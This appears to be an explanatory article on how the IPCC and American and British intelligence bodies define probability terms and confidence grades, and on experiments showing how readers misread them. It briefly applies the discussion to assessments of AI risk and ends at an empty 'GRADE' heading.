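# Confidence grades and probability terms in assessments of disputed evidence, from climate reports to AI risk

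## Why assessment bodies define their uncertainty words

An assessment body is a group that governments or public agencies appoint to judge the existing evidence on a question and summarise it for decision-makers. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body for climate science, which was founded in 1988 and does no research of its own. In slides for the IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026), the organisers summed up its role as "assessing, not just reviewing", meaning that its authors report what studies found and judge how far a reader can rely on it. They express that judgment with two sets of words, one for how probable something is and one for how good the evidence is. Intelligence agencies and medical reviewers have their own schemes for the same purpose.

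The IPCC's 2018 special report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, gave one of its findings both a probability term and a confidence grade. It concluded with "high confidence" that warming was "likely" to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. "High confidence" means that the IPCC judged the evidence to be good and found that the sources largely agreed. If the same probability came with low confidence, a minister deciding when to raise a sea wall would have more reason to expect the next few studies to change it.

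Governments also have to agree on these words. According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for participants in those workshops, scientists draft the reports over three to four years, and the panel's 195 member governments then approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line. After approval, according to cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, all the governments treat the findings as a shared factual basis. If each delegation understood "likely" differently, they could all approve the same sentence while agreeing on very little.

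### The terms

A finding is a single claim, worded so that it could be true or false. "At the current rate, warming will reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052" is a finding, but "climate change is a serious concern" is not. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains the rules that IPCC authors follow. Authors should word findings broadly enough to fit the evidence, but not so broadly that they become meaningless. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact, without an uncertainty label.

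Likelihood is the probability that the outcome described in a finding has occurred or will occur. Authors may base it on statistics, model runs or structured questioning of experts. A likelihood term is a word that the assessment body has assigned to a range of probabilities.

Confidence is a grade for how well the evidence supports a finding, and in IPCC reports it runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors assign it by weighing the evidence and the degree of agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically" and distinguished it from statistical confidence, as in a 95% confidence interval.

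A finding is more precise when its range is narrower or its claim is more specific. Authors can nearly always make a finding less likely to be wrong by making it less precise. For example, at the current rate, warming is more likely to reach 1.5°C at some time this century than between 2030 and 2052, because the century includes those years. But the wider range is less useful to someone planning a sea wall.

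Calibrated language means uncertainty words that a published scale defines in advance. Forecasters use "calibrated" in another sense, calling a person well calibrated if the things she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Suppose an assessment body publishes 100 findings that it calls "very likely", a term for at least 90% on the IPCC scale, and only 70 of them prove true. Its language was calibrated, since any reader could look up the term, but its probabilities were far too high. A published scale can help writer and reader attach the same number to a term, but it cannot make the number right. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned author teams that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. The noun "calibration" is best kept for the match between stated probabilities and what turns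 out to be true.

### Kent and the "serious possibility"

The best-known case for defining such words comes from American intelligence. On 20 March 1951 the Office of National Estimates, part of the CIA, issued an estimate of the chance that the Soviet Union or its satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and a committee of the intelligence agencies had approved it. The key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

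Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had presided over the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled that a few days after publication the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow Board members, whose answers ranged from 20 to 80 to 80 to 20. They had agreed on the sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was more likely than not. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the Board had spent five months agreeing only on wording.

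No invasion occurred in 1951, but that does not show whose odds were most accurate, since an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first picked eleven phrases and tried to attach odds to each, but gave up because their information could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They then started from the numbers and kept five grades. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but for which the evidence supported no odds, and ruled out putting "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. The IPCC has a similar rule, in which Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know.

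A few offices pasted the chart on the wall, and many people laughed at it. The colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" argued that such definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the term. Kent admitted that the point about readers had some truth, and he gave up hope of printing the chart at the back of every estimate. A survey supported his worry about the words themselves. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

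A table of odds also leaves out how much evidence supports a judgment, as one of Kent's own examples shows. A briefing officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance flight points out a new airfield on a map. He says it is "almost certainly" military and that its owners will "probably" improve the runways sooner or later. He has strong circumstantial evidence for the military use: military aircraft on the field, many of them in protected parking bays, and a support area like those at known bases. For the runway improvements, he has almost nothing beyond what it would be logical for the owners to do. Both words come from the same scale, so his listeners learn only that the first judgment is more probable than the second. He would need another label to tell them that the first rests on photographs and the second on a guess about the owners' plans.

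### Four kinds of contested evidence

Labels for the quality of evidence matter most when people dispute the evidence. It helps to distinguish four of the reasons they do so, because what would settle one kind of dispute may not help settle another.

- Studies with conflicting results. Two trials test the same drug on similar patients; one team finds fewer deaths and the other finds no difference. Larger trials, or a close look at how the two differed, may resolve it. Medical reviewers who use GRADE, a framework for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, treat inconsistency as a ground for concern in its own right.
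- One result read in different ways. Here people accept the observation and argue over what it means. In May 1951 the American estimators went back to Yugoslavia in *NIE-29/1* (1951). They recorded that the satellite states were still making military preparations and had become more able to attack with little or no warning, yet they did not think that this warranted the conclusion that an attack would take place. A build-up of that sort fits a plan to invade and also a plan to intimidate, and more photographs of the same build-up would not separate the two. Mastrandrea and colleagues cautioned that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from competing conceptual frameworks.
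- Sources with an interest in the outcome. A manufacturer tests its own drug, or a government stages what foreign observers are to see. Such sources may agree with one another perfectly, and the agreement counts for less than it appears to, because one interest lies behind them all or because unwelcome results stayed in a drawer. Publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print and others not, is another of GRADE's standard concerns.
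- Questions for which only theory or expert opinion exists. The event has not happened yet, or nobody can measure the thing. Kent's runways belong here, since the owners may not have made up their own minds. If a process is poorly known or beyond measurement, Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to assign no confidence level at all and to describe the state of evidence and agreement instead.

A dispute can be of several kinds at once. In 1951, the estimators were looking for signs of a decision that the Kremlin might not have made. Their evidence was an ambiguous build-up by governments that had good reason to mislead them.

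### The IPCC's guidance notes

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working Group II), and cutting emissions (Working Group III). Their authors come from different disciplines and write for readers in many languages, so the same everyday word can mean different things within one report. The IPCC issued its first common guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report. It held a workshop on uncertainty in 2004 and finished a second guidance note in July 2005, for the Fourth Assessment Report.

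The 2005 note gave authors three tools: descriptive terms for the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement, a numerical confidence scale, and a numerical likelihood scale. Working Group III used only the descriptive terms, Working Group II mixed confidence and likelihood, and Working Group I relied mostly on likelihood. In a paper for the plenary of the IPCC (2010), the co-chairs of Working Group II conceded that the distinction between the measures had not been completely clear and that the uneven usage had confused readers.

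By then the IPCC was under outside pressure as well. After journalists had taken up errors in the Fourth Assessment Report, it underwent an independent review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies; the IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026) lists uncertainty evaluation among the practices that changed as a result. The review shaped the third guidance note but did not set it in motion. The co-chairs of the working groups had already decided on a revision at a meeting in California on 6 and 7 July 2010, the council released its review on 30 August, and the new note followed in November. Six of the council's recommendations dealt with evidence and uncertainty, and the co-chairs answered them one by one in the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*:

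- All working groups should use the descriptive scale for evidence and agreement. The new note makes that evaluation the basis of every key finding.
- Authors should provide a traceable account, a written record of how they got from the sources to the rating. The note requires one for every key finding.
- Authors should give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence behind them, and should indicate where the numbers come from. The note ties probabilities to findings held with high or very high confidence.
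- Authors should not use the confidence scale to put subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes. The writers of the note took the numbers out of the scale.
- The likelihood scale should show numbers next to the words. The co-chairs promised to display the definitions more often.
- Where practical, authors should use formal procedures to obtain probabilities from experts. The note encourages this "when appropriate", which leaves the choice with the author team.

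In the Fourth Assessment Report (2007), "high confidence" meant a numerical chance of being correct. Since the Fifth (2013 and 2014), it has meant a qualitative judgment of evidence and agreement, so anyone comparing reports from before and after 2010 will find the same phrase used for different claims.

The IPCC did not update the note for its Sixth Assessment Report, despite complaints that authors had applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its three scales remained unclear. Janzwood discusses these complaints in *Confident, likely, or both* (2020).

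The IPCC's 2010 guidance note also appears to govern the Seventh Assessment Report. The IPCC does not seem to have published a revision by late 2026. When 240 experts met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 to plan the report, uncertainty language was not among the twelve cross-cutting topics listed by the IPCC (2025). The committee's February 2026 briefing, which the IPCC has not endorsed, still gave the 2010 note as the source for confidence statements. The committee also called frameworks such as GRADE complementary to the IPCC's guidance, and one aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews might strengthen uncertainty assessments. In a non-binding working paper, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, propose basing confidence statements about climate policies on systematic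 reviews where these exist, and offer interim steps where they do not.

A new note would come late for some authors, because expert review of Working Group I's first full draft ran from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). Governments have meanwhile been arguing about publication dates. Asianet Newsable reported in *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) that the October plenary in Addis Ababa was the sixth attempt since 2024 to end without a schedule.

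Assessments of the risks from advanced AI involve all four kinds of contested evidence. Test results conflict, researchers interpret the same behaviour differently, developers supply much of the evidence about their own systems, and there is little evidence about the gravest outcomes beyond theory and expert opinion. A minister who reads that such an outcome is "possible" needs to know what odds the writers had in mind, as the Policy Planning Staff did in 1951, and how much evidence supports those odds.

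## How words are tied to probability ranges, and how readers take them

American and British intelligence analysts also tie their likelihood terms to probability ranges, but their scales differ from the IPCC's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, gives the American scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). British analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official who sets standards for their work. The yardstick appears in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

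| IPCC | United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom (PHIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: ≈95% to <100% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: ≈80% to ≈90% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: ≈55% to ≈75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: ≈40% to <50% |
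| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: ≈25% to ≈35% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: ≈10% to ≈20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: >0% to ≈5% |

IPCC authors may also use three extra terms where they fit: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

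The scales attach different terms to the same probability. An event with a 40% chance is "about as likely as not" for the IPCC, "unlikely" for an American intelligence analyst and a "realistic possibility" for a British one. At 15%, the American analyst writes "very unlikely", but the strongest term the IPCC scale allows is "unlikely". Someone who reads both climate reports and intelligence assessments therefore has to interpret the same word differently in each.

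### Overlapping ranges, separate bands and gaps

On the IPCC scale, "likely" extends up to 100%, so it includes outcomes that are "very likely" or "virtually certain". The American and British scales instead give each term a separate range. An American analyst who writes "likely" means that the chance is between 55% and 80%.

Overlapping ranges suit authors who can defend only a lower limit. Suppose the evidence rules out any probability below 66%, but half the team would say 75% and the other half 95%. They can all accept "likely" on the IPCC scale. American analysts with the same disagreement would have to choose between "likely" and "very likely", or report both.

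People do not normally take "likely" to include near certainty. If a colleague says that a train is likely to be late, we assume she would have said "almost certain" had she thought so. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities* that a reader of the IPCC scale may wonder whether "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, or goes on to 100%. The IPCC means it to go on to 100%, which Wintle and colleagues call unintuitive. The overlap also lets authors be too cautious, because they can call a finding "likely" without breaking the definition even if they privately believe it has a 97% chance of being true. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to choose the language that conveys the most information, but a reader who sees only "likely" cannot tell whether they did.

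The American bands meet at their edges, so exactly 80% fits two terms. The IPCC's guidance note describes its boundaries as "fuzzy", which discourages arguments over whether a probability is 65% or 67%. The British yardstick has gaps between its bands. Taken literally, it has no term for 7%, 22% or 52%, and the gaps add up to 30 percentage points. The gaps matter less if analysts think in steps of five points, since every multiple of five except 50% falls in a band. "Realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%, so the yardstick has no term for even odds.

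### The ends of the scale

Most findings in a climate report concern fairly probable outcomes. For catastrophic risks, the low end of the scale matters more, and the three scales differ a good deal there. The IPCC has a term for chances below 1%. The British yardstick uses "remote chance" for everything up to about 5%, while the American bands stop at 1%, so they have no term for a one-in-a-thousand chance.

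Even the IPCC's term is very coarse for this purpose. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 0.9% probability and a 0.001% probability, a 900-fold difference. If a disaster that would kill ten million people has a 0.9% chance of happening in a given year, the expected toll for that year is 90,000 deaths. At 0.001%, it is 100. If the yearly chance stays the same and one year does not affect the next, the first disaster has about a 60% chance of happening at least once in a century, and the second about a 0.1% chance. A government would plan for these two risks quite differently.

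The British national security risk assessment generally includes a risk if the evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) probability of its occurring in the next year, according to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). "Remote chance" can therefore describe both a risk that just meets this threshold and one 5,000 times as probable, at the 5% top of the band.

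One remedy would be to add words for the bottom of the scale. Wintle and colleagues consider reserving some for the most extreme intervals, but they warn that more than seven verbal categories may be too many for readers to tell apart or remember. Authors can avoid this problem by using numbers, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year", which readers can understand without memorising a table. If the evidence cannot separate 0.9% from 0.001%, authors can say that the chance is below 1% and that they have no basis for a closer estimate. The IPCC's guidance already encourages authors to give numerical estimates for the tails of a distribution, meaning its least probable outcomes, because an improbable outcome can do great damage.

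### What a likelihood statement has to specify

A probability means little unless the reader knows what it refers to. ODNI asks analysts to state clearly the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, partly so that others can later check whether the judgment was accurate. For many findings, the conditions under which the probability applies matter as much.

One sentence from the IPCC's 2007 report has all of these parts. If greenhouse gas emissions continue at or above current rates (the condition), changes in the global climate system during the 21st century (the period) will "very likely" be larger than those of the 20th (the outcome). If emissions fell sharply and the changes turned out small, the finding would not be wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

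The outcome is the part authors most often leave vague. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, give the example of an IPCC finding that the ocean circulation carrying warm water northwards in the Atlantic was "very unlikely" to undergo a "large abrupt transition" during the 21st century. Two readers may disagree about this finding because they attach different numbers to "very unlikely", or because only one of them counts a 30% slowdown over forty years as large and abrupt. A table of likelihood terms helps only with the first disagreement.

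For its public risk register, the British government defines each scenario before estimating its probability. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the percentage chance of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which for flooding would mean a flood of a described severity rather than any flood. For malicious risks such as terrorism, assessors instead weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the targets, and use the PHIA yardstick to arrive at a percentage that they can plot beside those for other risks.

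A conditional probability needs careful wording because readers can mistake it for a prediction. Suppose a hostile government has a 10% chance of obtaining a certain weapon, and a 90% chance of using it if it does. If the government obtains the weapon, its use is "very likely" on both the American and the IPCC scale. But the chance that the government will obtain the weapon and use it is 9%, which is "very unlikely" on both scales. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors evaluate the cause and the effect separately and report how certain they are of each. The UK Government warns its analysts against the wording "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which gives neither the probability of X nor the probability of Y if X occurs.

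### What readers make of the defined words

In 2009, Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as the IPCC defines them. They had 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few of them altered so that each of four terms ("very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely") appeared three times. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the IPCC meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

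Some volunteers saw only the words. Others could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table. Two further groups saw the numbers next to the term in the sentence, and one of these groups saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's.

Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%, although it means at least 90%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33%. The table helped only a little. Budescu and colleagues found that, for the four main terms, 6% of readers' ranges lay entirely inside the official ones without the table and 13.5% with it. For "very unlikely", about half of the readers gave a range entirely above the official limit of 10%, with or without the table.

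The test sentences may explain part of this. To get enough examples of the negative terms, the researchers rewrote some findings with a double negative, such as one that it was unlikely there had *not* been significant human-caused warming. Such wording might confuse anyone. But the trouble with "very likely" arose in straightforward sentences.

Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson followed with a much larger study in 2014. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, described it to an IPCC meeting on communication in Oslo. The team collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 25 samples and 17 languages. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups and judged eight sentences from IPCC reports. One group could consult the IPCC's table, and the other saw the numerical range in every sentence.

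In all 25 samples, the public read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of participants took "very likely" in a sentence about heat waves to mean around 70%.

This shift towards the middle misleads readers at both ends of the scale. Readers who take "very likely" as 70% underestimate the probability of the warming that the IPCC expects, and those who take "very unlikely" as 30% overestimate the probability of remote disasters. Someone comparing a probable, moderate harm with an improbable, terrible one would therefore see too small a difference between their probabilities.

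Professionals interpret these terms inconsistently too. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who are trained to tie particular phrases to particular numbers, varied as much as anyone else when the context changed. Ho and her co-authors concluded that the Canadian and British intelligence analysts they worked with did not understand the terms in the way their organisations' scales defined them. Still, most of the evidence comes from members of the public, and a minister's scientific adviser who works with IPCC reports every month may well do better.

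### How much printing the numbers helps

In the 2009 experiment, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the official range when they saw only the words, and 41% did when the numbers appeared beside the words. Adding the numbers raised the median reading of "very likely" from 86% to 90% and lowered that of "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%, which was still above the official range. In the 2014 study, 40% of readings matched the IPCC's ranges when the numbers were in the text, compared with 27% when they were in a table.

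Wintle and colleagues tested the same idea on the American scale. Their 924 participants, just over half of them in Australia, had signed up earlier to hear about a larger research project. They read eight statements from published American intelligence reports in one of four formats: the probability words alone, with a link to the table, with a box that showed the range when the reader pointed at the words, or with the range in brackets after them.

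The researchers mainly measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the one in ICD 203. If a participant thought that "very unlikely" meant 1 to 15%, and ICD 203 defines it as 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points (from 5 to 15) of the 19 they cover together (from 1 to 20), an overlap of about 53%. The average overlap was 32% for the words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up box and 66% with brackets.

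Brackets did so much better largely because people did not look at the guidelines in the other formats. Only 47% of the participants given the link clicked on it, and those who did clicked for about two of the eight statements. Of those given the pop-up box, 46% reported using it. In the 2014 study, people opened the table only about one time in eight. An assessment body that defines its terms in an annex should assume that most readers will never see the definitions.

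The following table gives the share of readers' best estimates that fell inside the official range. This share is an easier test than overlap, because only one number from each reader has to fall inside the range.

| Experiment | Scale | Without numbers beside the word | With numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 2009 | IPCC | 47% (no table, or table available) | 59% |
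| Multi-country study, 2014 | IPCC | 27% (table available) | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | ICD 203 | 59% (no table), 64% (table available) | 82% |

The benefit is consistent and moderate in size, between 12 and 23 percentage points. The difference between the scales is harder to interpret. Readers did better on the American scale without help than the 2014 participants did on the IPCC scale with the numbers shown. The American scale's separate ranges may be one reason, as Wintle and colleagues suggest. But its "very likely" also starts at 80%, closer to where people already put the phrase, and the samples and subject matter were different. None of these experiments compared overlapping and separate ranges while keeping everything else the same.

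Many people gave the wrong number even though the right one was in the sentence. They may have reported their own beliefs instead of what the sentence meant. A reader who doubts climate science, for example, may see "very likely (greater than 90%)" and write down 60% because that is what he believes. The 2009 experiment found no consistent link between readers' attitudes and their answers, but later studies by Budescu's team did find a link with ideology and beliefs about climate change. Printing numbers can correct a misunderstanding of the term, but it helps less when readers disagree with the estimate.

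Another approach is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the meanings people already give the words. For the climate version, Budescu explains, they took the numbers that American participants attached to each phrase and set the boundaries between neighbouring terms to produce the most agreement. When they applied the new scale to answers from British and Australian participants, about 40% matched it, compared with 26% for the IPCC's scale. The 2014 study got roughly the same gain by printing the IPCC's own ranges.

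This solution has a serious drawback for catastrophic risk. People use "very likely" and "very unlikely" loosely, so a scale based on their usage has wider probability ranges at both ends. Readers would understand it more easily but learn less from it about improbable disasters.

The IPCC has taken up little of this advice, although a co-author of Budescu's wrote in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) that it had amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 paper. The table for the 2007 report gave "likely" as "> 66%", whereas the 2010 note gives "66–100%". This may be an improvement, since Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers strayed less towards 50% when they saw both limits. But the note does not require authors to print the range each time they use a term.

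After the 2014 study appeared, Verma, Howgego and Padma asked IPCC authors about it for the news site SciDev.Net. Shreekant Gupta, who had coordinated the chapter on risk and uncertainty in the latest mitigation report, thought the panel should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft that report's summary, saw no reason for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had raised a serious objection. Kent's colleagues on the Board of National Estimates had also not objected to "serious possibility", although they took it to mean different odds.

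### Phrases that point towards or away from the event

"There is a small probability of flooding" and "flooding is unlikely" can describe the same odds, but the first phrase draws attention to the flood and the second to its absence. Linguists and psychologists call the first kind of phrase positive and the second negative. All the IPCC's standard terms for low probabilities are negative.

Readers disagree more about what number a negative phrase stands for than a positive one. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of readers' best estimates was about 21 percentage points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people tend not to notice when things fail to happen, so they get less practice at judging them.

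Whether a phrase is worded positively or negatively can also change a decision, even when the probability is the same. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that it had "some possibility" of working as when they read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Other participants had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

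In eight preregistered experiments with a total of 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that people took negative phrases for low probabilities as a sign of lower scientific consensus (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, 2025). A reader told that an ice sheet is "unlikely" to collapse rapidly may therefore conclude that scientists are divided about it, even if they all agree that the chance is about 20%.

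The scales can differ in whether their term for a given probability emphasizes that an event might happen or that it might not. For a probability of 42%, American analysts write "unlikely" and British analysts write "realistic possibility". These experiments suggest that the British wording would cause more alarm, although the odds are the same.

Giving a number does not remove the effect, because a number also draws attention to one outcome or the other. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest that authors report both. They also note that readers may interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. "Unlikely" may therefore suggest a different number in a sentence about crop yields than in one about the end of civilisation.

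### Six languages

The United Nations works in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, and the probability terms in an international assessment have to keep their meaning in all six. A translator needs seven phrases that readers will put in the right order and, ideally, about the right distance apart. A dictionary can give a standard word for "likely", but it doesn't show whether people in Cairo use that word for 60% or for 85%.

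Chinese readers' interpretations differ more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' do, and they also vary more from reader to reader. In the 2014 study, the bias towards 50% appeared in every language, so it is not specific to English. The study also provides the best argument for including numbers in a multilingual report, because people interpreted the terms more similarly across languages when the ranges appeared beside the words. A figure such as "90–100%" is the same in every language, so delegations from different countries can check their own word against it.

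Budescu and colleagues also recommended building all the terms from one stem, as in "likely", "very likely" and "unlikely", so that the modifiers show the order. Such a set should be easier to translate than one that includes "remote chance" and "realistic possibility", which have no obvious place in the order.

### Words or numbers

An assessment body might drop probability terms and report only numbers. Readers don't need a table of definitions to understand a number. Numbers can also show the difference between 0.9% and 0.001%, and a later reviewer can compare them with what happened.

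Practitioners expect readers to mistake numerical probabilities for measurements. The UK Government explains that British analysts use terms instead of figures such as 55% because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure might make them look overly precise. Canadian analysts had the same worry when a colleague named Barnes promoted numbers in his intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011, so that an attack might be described as "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, the analysts at first resisted the numbers, especially percentages, because readers might think someone had calculated them. Barnes reported that people got used to the numbers and that the change drew more attention to the judgments themselves. His account is encouraging, but he was assessing his own project, and it was not a controlled test.

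Concern about false precision is a good reason not to write "63%", but a weak reason to leave out a range. British analysts who write "likely" have already committed themselves to about 55 to 75%, so adding those figures in brackets makes the judgment no more precise. It only prevents readers from substituting their own figures. Authors can also give a narrower range when they know more. Budescu and colleagues proposed that one IPCC finding might read "likely (66%–85%)" and another "likely (80%–90%)". In their research, volunteers who saw narrower ranges in the text gave narrower ranges in their answers.

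Words have some uses that a range lacks. According to Budescu and colleagues, they let authors who disagree sign the same sentence, although the researchers suspected that readers' interpretations often vary more than the authors' opinions did. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* reports experiments in which participants more often chose words for uncertainty that came from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers for uncertainty about how often something happens. Most of that difference disappeared once the experimenters held the precision of the information constant, which suggests that people choose words mainly because they have only a rough idea.

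Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly than a recommendation. A friend who says that rain is "quite possible" is telling you to take an umbrella. A body that is supposed to inform governments and leave the decision to them therefore has reason to prefer numbers. The evidence on credibility is mixed. Compared with words, numbers made forecasters more credible when a low-probability forecast proved inaccurate and less credible when such a forecast proved accurate. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

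The experiments favour printing the numerical range beside the word every time, and using numbers alone for probabilities below about 1%, where no scale has enough words. When a judgment is too rough even for a wide range, authors should give no probability and describe the evidence instead. A defined word such as "likely" would not solve the problem, because it stands for a range too, 66 to 100%, which the authors would still have to defend.

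## How a confidence level is assigned

When IPCC authors cannot defend a probability range, they can often still assign a confidence level by following the steps that Mastrandrea and colleagues set out. An invented finding illustrates these steps: "Mangrove belts reduce storm damage to the villages behind them."

### The IPCC's steps

The author team first rates the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type (measurements, models, theory, expert judgment), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence give consistent results. Suppose the team has eight sound field studies from three countries, all of which found less damage behind mangroves, and wave models that explain why trees would slow the water. The team rates this evidence "medium" because five of the eight studies concern the same cyclone.

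The team then rates agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". It chooses "high" because nearly every specialist who has written on mangroves accepts the finding.

The two ratings place the finding in one of nine cells in a grid. The table shows what Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to do in each cell. "Summary terms" are the two ratings, given instead of a confidence level, as in "limited evidence, low agreement".

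| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise summary terms | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise summary terms | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise summary terms |
| Low agreement | Summary terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise summary terms |

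Next, the team picks one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. In the IPCC's version of the grid, the shading darkens towards the top right corner to show that confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no cell is labelled with a level. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors could assign different levels to findings with the same ratings for evidence and agreement. The guidance would therefore allow one team to give the mangrove finding high confidence because it trusts the physics of the wave models, and another to give it medium confidence because most of the field studies depend on one storm.

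A reader therefore cannot tell from "medium confidence" which ratings produced it. A stricter grid, with one level in each cell, would solve that problem but would require just as much judgment, because the evidence rating already combines several qualities that have no common unit. Harris (2021), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, asks how a team should rate a large amount of good, independent data with inconsistent results, or a large amount of poor data with consistent ones. The guidance has no formula for this, and a defensible one is hard to imagine.

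Mastrandrea and colleagues also told authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain carefully why they included them. So reports leave out many claims that are as weakly supported as the low-confidence findings they include.

### The traceable account

Because the grid leaves the choice of level open, the team has to explain its choice in the chapter. This traceable account describes the evidence and the agreement, the standards the authors applied, how they reconciled different lines of evidence and what they assumed. For the mangrove finding, it might read:

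"Eight field studies compared villages behind mangroves with villages on open coast, and all found less damage behind mangroves. Wave models support the effect for wide belts, but we found no study of the strongest storms. We chose medium rather than high confidence because five of the eight studies concern the same cyclone, and because villages that kept their mangroves may also have been richer and better built."

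A later team could see from this account which new study would justify a higher level. The team could also dispute a particular step, which it could not do if given only the words "medium confidence".

Under the guidance, authors who know the direction of an effect but not its size should explain how far they can rule out an effect in the opposite direction. If the confidence grade is particularly sensitive to an assumption, they should also grade their confidence in that assumption.

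The biodiversity panel IPBES (the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services) also asks its authors to name the source of any low confidence. Its guide for authors distinguishes vague terms, unpredictable systems, limits of methods and data, and differences in how people understand the world. A definition can fix a vague term and better-designed studies can fill a gap in the data, but more research on next year's weather can only measure its variability, not reduce it to nothing. Where people value wild nature and farmland wildlife differently, as in arguments over organic farming, the guide suggests recording the different frameworks and integrating them where possible.

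### GRADE

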